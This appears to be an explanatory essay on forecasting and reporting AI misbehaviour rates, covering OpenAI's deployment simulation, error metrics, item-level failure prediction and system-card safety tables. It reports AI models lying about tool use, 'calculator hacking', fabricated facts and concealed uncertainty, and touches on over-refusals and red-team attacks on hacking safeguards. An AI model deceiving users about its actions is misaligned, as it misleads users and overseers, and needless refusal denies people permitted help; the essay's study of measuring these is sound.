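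Williams and colleagues studied four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of deception. In one of these, calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

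Replayed conversations look like real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. For ordinary safety and ability tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release and revised them afterwards, but did not look at the outcomes until the revised forecasts were final.

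### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and observed rates for 20 categories in each of three releases. Across these 60 forecasts, the correlation between the two rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

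The simulation was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's existing test, made of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, got seven right. Three of its six mistakes were about extremism, where none of the models gave unsafe replies to its prompts, so it could not predict a change.

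These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

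A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the score that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance (p = 0.66). The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a median error factor of about 1.5 for both methods, and log-scale correlations of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so almost any sensible forecast will have a high correlation.

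Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But the old rates are bound to be wrong by at least that factor in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will be in it. Individual cases are better evidence. Lying about tools tripled, as the simulation predicted almost exactly. But calculator hacking also tripled, and the simulation had predicted that it would nearly disappear.

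The retrospective audit of simulated replies did better with calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It showed that OpenAI would have found the behaviour before release.

### Two errors in one forecast

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users now have different conversations. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the rate when model $A$ replies to conversations taken from model $B$, and $r(A)$ the rate in real use. Then

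$$\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{forecast ratio}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{conversation-sample ratio}}$$

Suppose the simulated environment doubles the rate of some misbehaviour, and the older conversations halve it. The forecast would match the true rate. Williams and colleagues note that the two errors can partially cancel. If engineers then made the environment fully realistic, the forecast would drop to half the true rate, and the improved method would look worse.

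For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the forecast ratio was 0.048, so the environment ratio was between 0.02 and 0.12. That means that even on the right conversations, the simulated GPT-5.4 showed this behaviour 8 to 52 times too rarely.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. Tool use is a harder problem because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For coding agents, they had another model simulate the tools' responses. When this model could consult the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, a judge trying to tell a simulated run from a real one was wrong 49.5%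 of the time, about as often as by guessing. Without these aids, the judge was wrong 11.6% of the time.

Forecasts also depend on which conversations are used. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, so Williams and colleagues now suggest using the most recent data. They also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that outside researchers could use. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's own recent data.

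### Errors across categories

Forecast errors can also cancel between categories. For GPT-5.4, the 20 forecasts add up to 1,222 per 100,000 and the observed rates to 1,444, so the forecast total was 15% too low. (One reply can count in several categories, so these totals aren't shares of bad replies.) The mean error was −11 per 100,000 and the mean absolute error was 24, so just over half of the absolute error cancelled out. The forecast was 195 too low for fabricated facts and 92 too high for concealed uncertainty, and these two categories made up most of the absolute error.

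The error factor that Williams and colleagues use prevents this. If $p$ is the forecast rate and $\theta$ the observed one, it is

$$\max\left(\frac{p}{\theta}, \frac{\theta}{p}\right) = e^{|\log(p/\theta)|}$$

This is an absolute error on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts of twice the true rate and half the true rate both get a factor of 2, so they can't offset each other. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count to keep the factor finite when a count is zero. A factor also suits rare events, because an error of 3 per 100,000 is trivial for fabricated facts but large for extremism.

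Like other absolute errors, the error factor doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. A summary of error factors therefore can't show that eight of the 11 harmful-content forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low and only two were too high.

The median also doesn't reflect how large the nine worst errors are, because with 20 categories it is the average of the tenth and eleventh largest. GPT-5.4's median would still be about 1.5 if the forecast for calculator hacking had been wrong by a factor of 2,000 instead of 21. OpenAI does say that the largest errors can be roughly ten times the median and that they make the method less trustworthy for release decisions.

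### A score dominated by common misbehaviour

Error factors don't lend themselves to statistical testing, so Williams and colleagues registered a likelihood score for their hypotheses. For each category, the average loss per reply is

$$-\theta\log p-(1-\theta)\log(1-p)$$

As with the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by giving the true rate. Subtracting the loss for a perfect forecast, $p = \theta$, leaves the excess loss caused by the error. When both rates are small, this is approximately

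$$\theta\log\frac{\theta}{p}-\theta+p = \theta\left(\frac{p}{\theta}-1-\log\frac{p}{\theta}\right)$$

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, and the whole is proportional to $\theta$. So an error by a given factor costs a hundred times as much in a category that is a hundred times as common:

| | Forecast per 100,000 | Observed per 100,000 | Error factor | Excess loss |
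|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 0.00073 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 0.00105 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 0.00014 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.00003 |
| Hypothetical overestimate | 536 | 268 | 2 | 0.00082 |

The score penalises the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking less than a twofold overestimate of something that happens 268 times per 100,000 replies. It also penalises overestimates more than underestimates, although underestimates are usually more dangerous before a release. At the same observed rate, a forecast 21 times too high receives about eight times the penalty of one 21 times too low.

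Weighting common misbehaviour heavily has some merit. The error on fabricated facts amounts to 195 unexpected bad replies per 100,000, compared with about 34 for calculator hacking. But Williams and colleagues write that they care less about absolute errors in frequency than about large multiplicative ones, and this score mostly doesn't measure those.

The comparison between the simulation and the old rates depends on very few categories. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for about 81% of the total size of the differences between the two methods. The simulation's loss was 0.000996 higher for fabricated facts and 0.000974 lower for lying about tools, so a large failure and a large success nearly cancelled out in the average.

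A single typing error changed the result. The registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look much worse than they were. The simulation had a lower average loss than the old rates with the wrong figure, though not significantly, and a higher one with the correct figure. Williams and colleagues found the mistake themselves and report both versions.

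### Which conversations fail

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was 15.9 per 100,000, exactly the observed rate. But the forecast was based on conversations with GPT-5.2 and the observed rate on different conversations with GPT-5.4, so the match doesn't show that the simulation identified the conversations in which GPT-5.4 would fail. The simulated model could have failed mostly on questions about weapons, and the real one mostly on questions about stalking. In terms of Murphy's decomposition, these forecasts have resolution between categories but none between conversations in the same category.

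A matched comparison could test whether simulated replies misbehave in the same conversations as real ones. An evaluator would take conversations in which GPT-5.4's real reply misbehaved, replay each many times with GPT-5.4, and count how often the simulated replies misbehave. Because replies are partly random, many would be fine even in a perfect simulation. For a baseline, the evaluator would also replay conversations in which a first simulated reply had misbehaved. If misbehaviour recurred much less often in the first set than in the second, simulated misbehaviour would be concentrated in different conversations from real misbehaviour.

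This would take only about 25,000 replies. At 35.2 per 100,000, the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations contain about 250 cases of calculator hacking, and each would be replayed 100 times. Williams and colleagues have already replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 to measure the environment ratio, but they published only the rates.

Replaying the same conversations with an old and a new model would show which ones change from acceptable behaviour to misbehaviour, or the reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continued the same conversations from coding work by OpenAI's staff. Both models misbehaved at the second-highest severity level in 0.01% of cases. The card also reports that some behaviours became more common, such as making changes when the user had only asked a question. But it doesn't give the number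 of conversations that got worse or better, so readers can't tell whether the two models' serious failures occurred in the same conversations.

### Predicting success item by item

Other researchers try to predict results without running the model on the new items. Even a benchmark's average score is hard to predict this way. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 descriptions of tests and asked it to predict the scores of two older models. On results published in 2025, its predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the mean score.

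Predicting how a model will do on an individual item requires some record of where it has succeeded before. An assessor is a separate model that learns from this record and estimates the probability that the language model will answer a new prompt correctly. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. The assessor rejects prompts for which the estimated probability of a correct answer is too low, and the evaluator measures the language model's accuracy on the rest. Pairs score higher when they can keep more prompts while staying below a chosen error rate. A less accurate model can therefore outscore a more accurate one if its failures are easier to predict.

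The first results were poor. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors and measured how well each assessor separated successes from failures. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a random failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Most assessors were about as good as guessing, and only a few came near 0.7. The share of prompts that a model and assessor pair could keep fell sharply when the permitted error rate dropped from 20% to 10%, and was close to zero below 5%, the range that matters most for safety.

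Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, got much better predictions by describing what each item demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. They used a language model to rate 16,108 test items on these scales, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple classifier to learn which combinations of demands led to failure.

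The average AUROC was 0.84 on items similar to those in the training data, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. An assessor that read the full text of each question also scored 0.84 on familiar items, but only 0.69 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues point out that the model's average accuracy gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it is the same number for every item.

A later version of the study appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's summary of it, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure is probably the AUROC, which the earlier version gives as 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models, rather than the share of correct predictions. The difference matters because GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so always predicting success for it would be correct 71% of the time.

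A failure predictor can score well overall by identifying only which items are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a 10% failure risk to every attempt at the first task and 90% to every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it assigns every attempt the same risk.

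In the larger tests, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUROC were between different tasks or models. Monitors applied to the early part of an attempt had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, and stopping bad attempts early saved resources only when the AUROC was above about 0.84. So evaluators can use these predictors to help choose which prompts to test more heavily, but can't yet use them to identify early which attempt will fail.

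The work above concerns success at tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest applying the same framework to safety, where the closest result so far is the Broadwaters' ranking of prompts by predicted risk. Prediction is less useful when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an assessor flags 1% of conversations and catches half of all calculator hacking. Of the 1,000 conversations it would flag out of 100,000, about 18 would contain the behaviour.

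### The case for forecasting rates

Developers have a good reason to forecast rates instead of individual failures. If a service sends a billion replies, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 means 352,000 cases of calculator hacking, whichever conversations they occur in. Someone deciding whether this is acceptable, or how many reports to expect, needs the total. Forecasting errors on individual conversations don't affect that estimate if they cancel out.

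Tests made of difficult prompts are a poor guide to this total. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 21% of its replies to OpenAI's difficult prompts but in only 0.06% of its replies in real conversations. It produced no extremist content on the difficult prompts, but about 0.005% of its replies in real conversations contained some. OpenAI also argues that a random sample of real conversations includes situations that no test writer thought of, and that a developer can extend the sample by spending more on computing instead of writing new tests. Because the forecast is a number, anyone with access to the real conversations can check it after release.

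OpenAI makes this case only for behaviour common enough to measure, and it doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, it still relies on red-teaming and adversarial tests. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, or extrapolating from small samples as Jones and colleagues did.

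## When an average is enough for a decision

A developer can decide whether 352,000 cases of calculator hacking are acceptable without knowing which conversations they occur in. The same reasoning supports a general argument for using averages, which has four premises.

Suppose people send a model $N$ requests, and a share $w_i$ of them resemble test item $i$. Let $p_i$ be the item's failure probability and $c_i$ the cost of one failure. The first premise is that harms add up across uses, so that

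$$\text{expected harm} = N\sum_i w_i\,c_i\,p_i$$

The second is that every failure of the kind in question costs about the same amount, $c$. The third is that the test contains items in the same proportions as real use, so that $\sum_i w_i p_i$ equals the aggregate rate $\bar p$. The fourth is that nobody chooses requests because the model fails on them. Together they give

$$\text{expected harm} = N\,c\,\bar p$$

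Imagine a shop whose chatbot quotes the wrong delivery fee in 2% of a million conversations, and each mistake costs the shop $5. The shop loses $100,000 whether the mistakes all concern parcels to Norway or are spread across many countries. If an update fixes the fees for Norway but breaks them for Portugal, and the shop has equally many customers in both countries, the loss stays the same. The average is therefore enough to decide whether to use the chatbot, although the shop needs item-level results to repair it.

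The argument is valid, so anyone who wants more than an average has to say which premise fails.

### Harms that don't add up

Suppose two software agents each get 1% of their steps wrong on 50-step tasks, where a single wrong step ruins the task. The first agent's errors fall at random, so it ruins about 39% of its tasks. The second agent gets half the steps wrong in 2% of its tasks and none wrong in the rest, so it ruins only 2%. Both have the same average error per step, but the first ruins about 20 times as many tasks.

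An evaluator can fix this by counting ruined tasks instead of wrong steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring an agent's behaviour over the whole task. The share of ruined tasks is still an average, but it can be enough for a decision because the harm from separate tasks usually adds up.

Other cases are harder to handle with an average. If a chatbot reveals a company's master password, the first leak does nearly all the harm, so the company needs to know the chance of at least one leak rather than the expected number of leaks. Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that doubling the failure rate on extremism prompts may far more than double the harm, because some risks spread through society.

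### Failures of unequal cost

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 test prompts, and every failure is a rude joke. An update removes 50 of the jokes, but the model now also gives working instructions for a toxin on five prompts. Its failure rate drops from 1.00% to 0.55%. If one set of instructions is as bad as 10,000 rude jokes, the total harm has risen 500-fold.

In principle, the evaluator can weight each failure by its severity and recompute the average, but few benchmarks provide usable weights. Yu and colleagues' review includes 36 benchmarks that distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of them give a principled justification for their levels.

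Even with good data on costs, the average may depend on very rare cases. Yu and colleagues roughly estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users. They multiply the failure rate by how often such cases arise and lead to a lawsuit, then by a typical US damages award of about $31,600, and get around $10,000 a year. But awards within two standard deviations of the typical one, on a logarithmic scale, range from $345 to $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, which would raise the estimate to about $130,000 a year. Around 60% of that expected cost would come from the largest 2% of awards.

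Safety engineers deal with this by setting a separate limit for the worst outcomes. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), every safety-critical field sets target probabilities for catastrophic failures. If help with toxins has its own limit, a developer can't offset five sets of instructions for making them by removing any number of rude jokes.

A summary of each model's worst results is another option, but it changes a decision only if it ranks models differently from the average. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models grade 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unreliable information and other harms. They propose excluding any model whose average harm score on its worst 5% of prompts exceeds a limit, whatever its overall average.

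Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower average harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher score on its worst prompts (3.78 against 3.50). The other 54 pairs of models rank in the same order on both measures, so a limit on the average would nearly always have excluded the same models as a limit on the worst-prompt score. One reason is that the worst 5% of prompts contribute between a fifth and a half of each model's average.

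### Use that differs from the test

The forecast of 10% for all four prompt families was too high by 8 points for fraud and 10 for weapons, and too low by 8 for hacking and 10 for drugs. These errors cancel if people send equally many prompts from each family, but not in most other mixes. If all use moves to hacking and drugs, in equal parts, the true failure rate becomes 19%, and a mean error of zero becomes an underestimate of 9 points. In general, for signed errors $e_i$,

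$$\text{mean error in use} = \sum_i w_i\,e_i$$

Smaller shifts matter much less. If 60% of prompts are about hacking or drugs instead of 50%, the forecast is only 1.8 points too low. Moving a tenth of the traffic between families changes the mean error by at most 2 points, because the errors for any two families differ by at most 20 points. An evaluator who knows the spread of errors between families can therefore work out how large a shift in traffic would have to be to matter.

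Tests and real use can differ by far more than that. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), prompts from two popular sets of harmful requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another, on a measure of shared wording, but only 0.057 to ordinary chatbot queries. (They may still resemble the requests of real attackers, which the comparison did not cover.)

Yu and colleagues show how much the weights can matter. A 2024 version of GPT-4o refused about half the test prompts for sexual content and about half for violence and extremism. In WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, 5.9% of queries were sexual and 0.8% concerned violence or extremism. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of queries suggests unsafe sexual content would be about seven times as common in use as unsafe content about violence or extremism. This assumes the model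 treats real requests like test prompts, which Yu and colleagues did not check.

If nobody knows the mix of difficulty in real use, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes giving every level of difficulty equal weight. This favours no level, but it would match real use only by luck.

A model can also change how people use it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives an invented example in which two models each complete 90% of routine tasks. The stronger model completes 70% of difficult tasks and the weaker one 30%, so the stronger model has a higher average on any fixed mix that includes difficult tasks. But suppose its users then bring it more difficult tasks, so that these make up eight-ninths of its requests and only one-ninth of the weaker model's. The stronger model now succeeds on 72% of its requests and the weaker one on 83%.

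The stronger model fails more often, but it hasn't become worse, since it completes far more difficult tasks. If failures on difficult tasks are also more harmful, a model that is safer on every item could cause more harm in use.

### Searching for data on which good models do badly

Image classifiers that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually more accurate on data from a new source as well. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether this is true throughout the new data. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several tasks, most of them involving images, and wrote an algorithm called OODSelect to look for exceptions. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

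OODSelect gives every new example a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to make the correlation between the models' original accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted examples as negative as possible, while keeping the subset close to a chosen size. In effect, it searches for the subset of new data on which the usual ranking of models is most misleading.

The correlation was 0.86 on 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. This is a large-scale example of cancellation. If a better model loses one point of accuracy on those 55,000 X-rays, it has to gain more than 3.3 points on the other 16,433 to be more accurate overall.

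The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or below ranged from 6% of the new data, for a set of sketches, to about 75%, for the X-rays. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This claim is stronger than the percentages support. A correlation of −0.3 means that models with higher original accuracy tended to do somewhat worse on the subset, but the model with the highest original accuracy may still have been far from the worst there.

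The large size of these subsets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a search like this can find a large bad subset by chance. For example, if model A gets 90% of 1,000 items right, model B gets 80%, and their errors are independent, then only A is right on 180 items and only B is right on 80. If we leave out 101 of the items that only A gets right, B is ahead on the remaining 899, about 90% of the test.

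Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by choosing each subset with one group of models and measuring the correlation on other models. The reversal persisted, and on the X-rays it was weaker but still present even when the two groups used different types of neural network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified items had a correlation near zero, so item difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

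These checks make it unlikely that the reversals are an accident of particular models. They don't show that the reversals would occur with new patients, because the second group of models classified the same X-rays as the first. A hospital would also need a way to recognise patients in the bad subset. The available labels are only weakly informative, since one for pleural conditions (diseases of the lining around the lungs) applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all of them. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried having AI models describe the subsets, but one suggested description wrongly called a set of ordinary photographs "x-ray or radiographic".

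A search that finds nothing is weak evidence too, because the algorithm may miss the worst subset. General-purpose models that match images with text showed no reversal on the selected subsets, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The study didn't test chatbots or refusals. It shows that the model with the better average can be the wrong choice for a large share of new cases, but not how often this happens with the models that safety evaluators test.

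### Measuring how evenly a score is spread

An evaluator can divide a test into groups and measure how evenly a model performs across them, instead of searching for the worst subset. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) do this in *The Flaw of Averages* with a score called HARMONY. They ran 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and grouped the questions by how similar the model's predicted answers were, so the groups don't necessarily match subject areas.

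Let $a_i$ be the model's accuracy on group $i$, $v_i$ the group's share of the benchmark, and $\mu$ the overall accuracy. Each group gets a weight $m_i$ that is larger if the group is big and its accuracy is close to the average. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and HARMONY is their entropy, a standard measure of evenness, divided by its maximum for $k$ groups:

$$m_i \propto v_i\,\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right], \qquad \text{HARMONY} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^k m_i\log m_i$$

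The constant $b$ sets the distance that counts as far from the average. It is about 1.5 times the typical distance between the groups' accuracies and their median, or 2 points, whichever is larger.

A score near 1 should mean that the average represents the groups well. Applying the formula to some simple cases shows that it often doesn't:

| Success rates in four groups | Group sizes | HARMONY |
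|---|---|---|
| 98%, 82%, 100%, 80% (the four prompt families) | Equal | 1.00 |
| 10%, 18%, 82%, 90% | Equal | 1.00 |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 50% | Equal | 0.79 |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.12 |

The first two cases score almost exactly 1 because $b$ grows with the spread of the accuracies, so even large differences count as normal. In the last case, the average is exactly right for every group, but the score is very low because one group makes up nearly the whole test. HARMONY is better at detecting one group that stands out from the rest, as in the third case. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that the score isn't meant to measure the size of the differences and should complement the results for each group.

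Their rebalancing experiment bears more directly on the choice of weights. They reduced the weight of overrepresented groups by removing questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but changed considerably on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which may explain some of the difference. An average on PubMedQA therefore depends a good deal on which questions the benchmark happens to include. Neither result shows what mix of questions real users ask.

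### Someone who looks for the weakest item

An attacker can choose the prompts most likely to work instead of sending a representative sample. Among the four prompt families, an attacker who wants any harmful answer would ask about drugs and succeed 20% of the time, twice the average rate. The gap can be much larger when the attacker chooses individual prompts. If a model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, its failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who knows that prompt succeeds every time.

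It doesn't take many such attackers to make the average wrong. If a share $s$ of requests comes from people who know the weakest item, the failure rate in use is

$$(1-s)\,\bar p + s\,\max_i p_i$$

If one request in 1,000 is of this kind, this model's failure rate roughly doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The additional failures are probably also the most harmful, because the people who made those requests wanted the answer.

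An attacker who doesn't know which item is weakest and tries prompts at random succeeds at the average rate, so a low average slows the search. But once one attacker succeeds, others can copy the prompt. Attackers can also invent wordings that no test contains, and Angell and colleagues found that even an ordinary rewording can make a failure far more likely.

An attacker may therefore achieve a higher failure rate than the worst item in a test. That item's measured failure rate can also be higher than its true rate. If each of 1,000 items has a true failure rate of 1%, about four will fail at least twice in ten trials each by chance, so an evaluator should retest the items that appear worst.

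### Who bears the errors

Even if all four premises hold, two models with the same expected harm can distribute it very differently across people. Suppose a tenth of a service's requests are in Welsh. One model fails on 2% of all requests, while another fails on 20% of the Welsh ones and never on the rest. Replacing the first model with the second leaves total harm unchanged, but Welsh speakers now bear all of it, and the improvement for everyone else does not compensate them.

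Failure rates by group are not enough for a decision either, because an answer that is harmless to one person can ruin another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores the severity of a potential harm separately from the likelihood that a particular user will suffer it. Advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood score if the user has no income.

### Choosing a summary

The premises that fail determine what a decision-maker needs besides the average:

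| Decision | Summary that suffices |
|---|---|
| Budgeting for many small, similar failures in a known use | Average failure rate, weighted by use |
| Choosing a model for a known use where failures differ in cost | Average cost per request |
| Releasing a model whose use may change | Failure rate for each family of prompts, with a range of plausible mixes |
| Trusting an agent with long tasks | Share of whole tasks that it ruins |
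| Ruling out a catastrophic failure | Separate estimate of that failure's probability, with its uncertainty |
| Defending against attackers | Highest failure rates that a determined search finds |
| Judging whether harm falls fairly | Failure rates and costs for each group of users |
| Repairing a model | Results for each item |

An average can also be enough when the second and third premises hold only roughly. If no failure costs more than $c_{\max}$, and no item is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the test, then

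$$\text{expected harm} \le N\,c_{\max}\,r\,\bar p$$

For example, suppose a model fails on 0.1% of test items, no failure costs more than $10, and no kind of request is more than $r = 5$ times as common in use as in the test. Failures over a million requests then cost at most $50,000 on average, however they are distributed among the items. A company that can accept this loss doesn't need to check which items fail. The formula is of little use when an attacker sends the same prompt every time, because $r$ can then be as large as the number of items in the test.

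## What evaluators report and what they should add

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has one table for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. These are the results for three models, with the share of harmless responses turned into a failure rate:

| | Unsafe responses, API | Unsafe responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
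|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

(The API is the service for software developers, and Anthropic tested it without a system prompt. On Claude.ai, the consumer site, the system prompt contains safety instructions.)

Anthropic reports unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests separately, so readers can see both effects of the system prompt. The prompt removed about nine-tenths of Fable 5.1's unsafe responses, but it also led the model to refuse about one harmless request in 300.

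The tables can't show how results changed on individual prompts. On Claude.ai, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 failed almost equally often. If each prompt got one response, at most 0.93% of the prompts could have changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse between the two models. On the API, up to 3.06% of the prompts could have become safe while 5.33% became unsafe. Anthropic appears to have rerun the older models after updating the test, so it could probably already count these changes.

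Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API to requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly to see more kinds of possible failure, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. The true failure rate may therefore be lower than 5.33%, but Anthropic gives no grader error rates beside the tables.

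### Margins of error and numbers of attempts

Anthropic gives a margin of error for nearly every rate in the two tables, which is better than usual practice in safety benchmarks. But it doesn't state beside the tables how many prompts it used, how many responses it sampled for each, or how it calculated the margins.

This matters for Fable 5.1, whose unsafe rate on the API has a margin of ±0.73 points, compared with ±0.16 for Opus 5. If these are 95% intervals based on independent responses, they imply about 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5. Either Anthropic sampled far fewer responses from the newer model, or it calculated the two margins differently. The over-refusal rate of 0% has no margin, but with 3,600 responses it would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%.

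Anthropic discloses more about a new test of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. The test has 16 scenarios, with ten conversations for each. For a model that behaved appropriately in 80% of the 160 conversations, the margin of error would be about ±6 points if all the conversations were independent, and about ±20 points if the ten in each scenario always ended the same way.

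Anthropic reports how much effort attackers made as well as their results. In its test of hacking safeguards, an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times, and Anthropic runs the test eight times per model. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks on known software flaws. It reported 11 possible breaks, but none produced a complete attack using Fable 5.1 alone. Without the hours and number of requests, readers couldn't tell whether the lack of a complete attack was due to a strong safeguard or too little searching.

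OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer requests unnecessarily. Neither average improved at the other's expense, but Astra may still do worse than Sol on some prompts of both kinds. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

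Outside evaluators sometimes disagree about which model they are scoring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the example of Claude Fable 5, which hands some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% and switched models partway through. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so an evaluator who kept just the final responses would have missed it.

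### Proposals for better reporting

Burnell and colleagues proposed in 2023 that evaluators publish every recorded result for each system on each test item, along with the item's labels and features. They also wanted breakdowns by any feature likely to affect performance. They cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results.

In one example, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew only the overall scores might replace the radiologists, even though the individual results give it a good reason to use both.

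Item-level results for two versions of a model would show flips directly, but with only one trial per item, readers couldn't tell which flips were real. Burnell and colleagues don't set a minimum number of trials. They warn that small slices of data can produce findings by chance, and recommend choosing the important features in advance.

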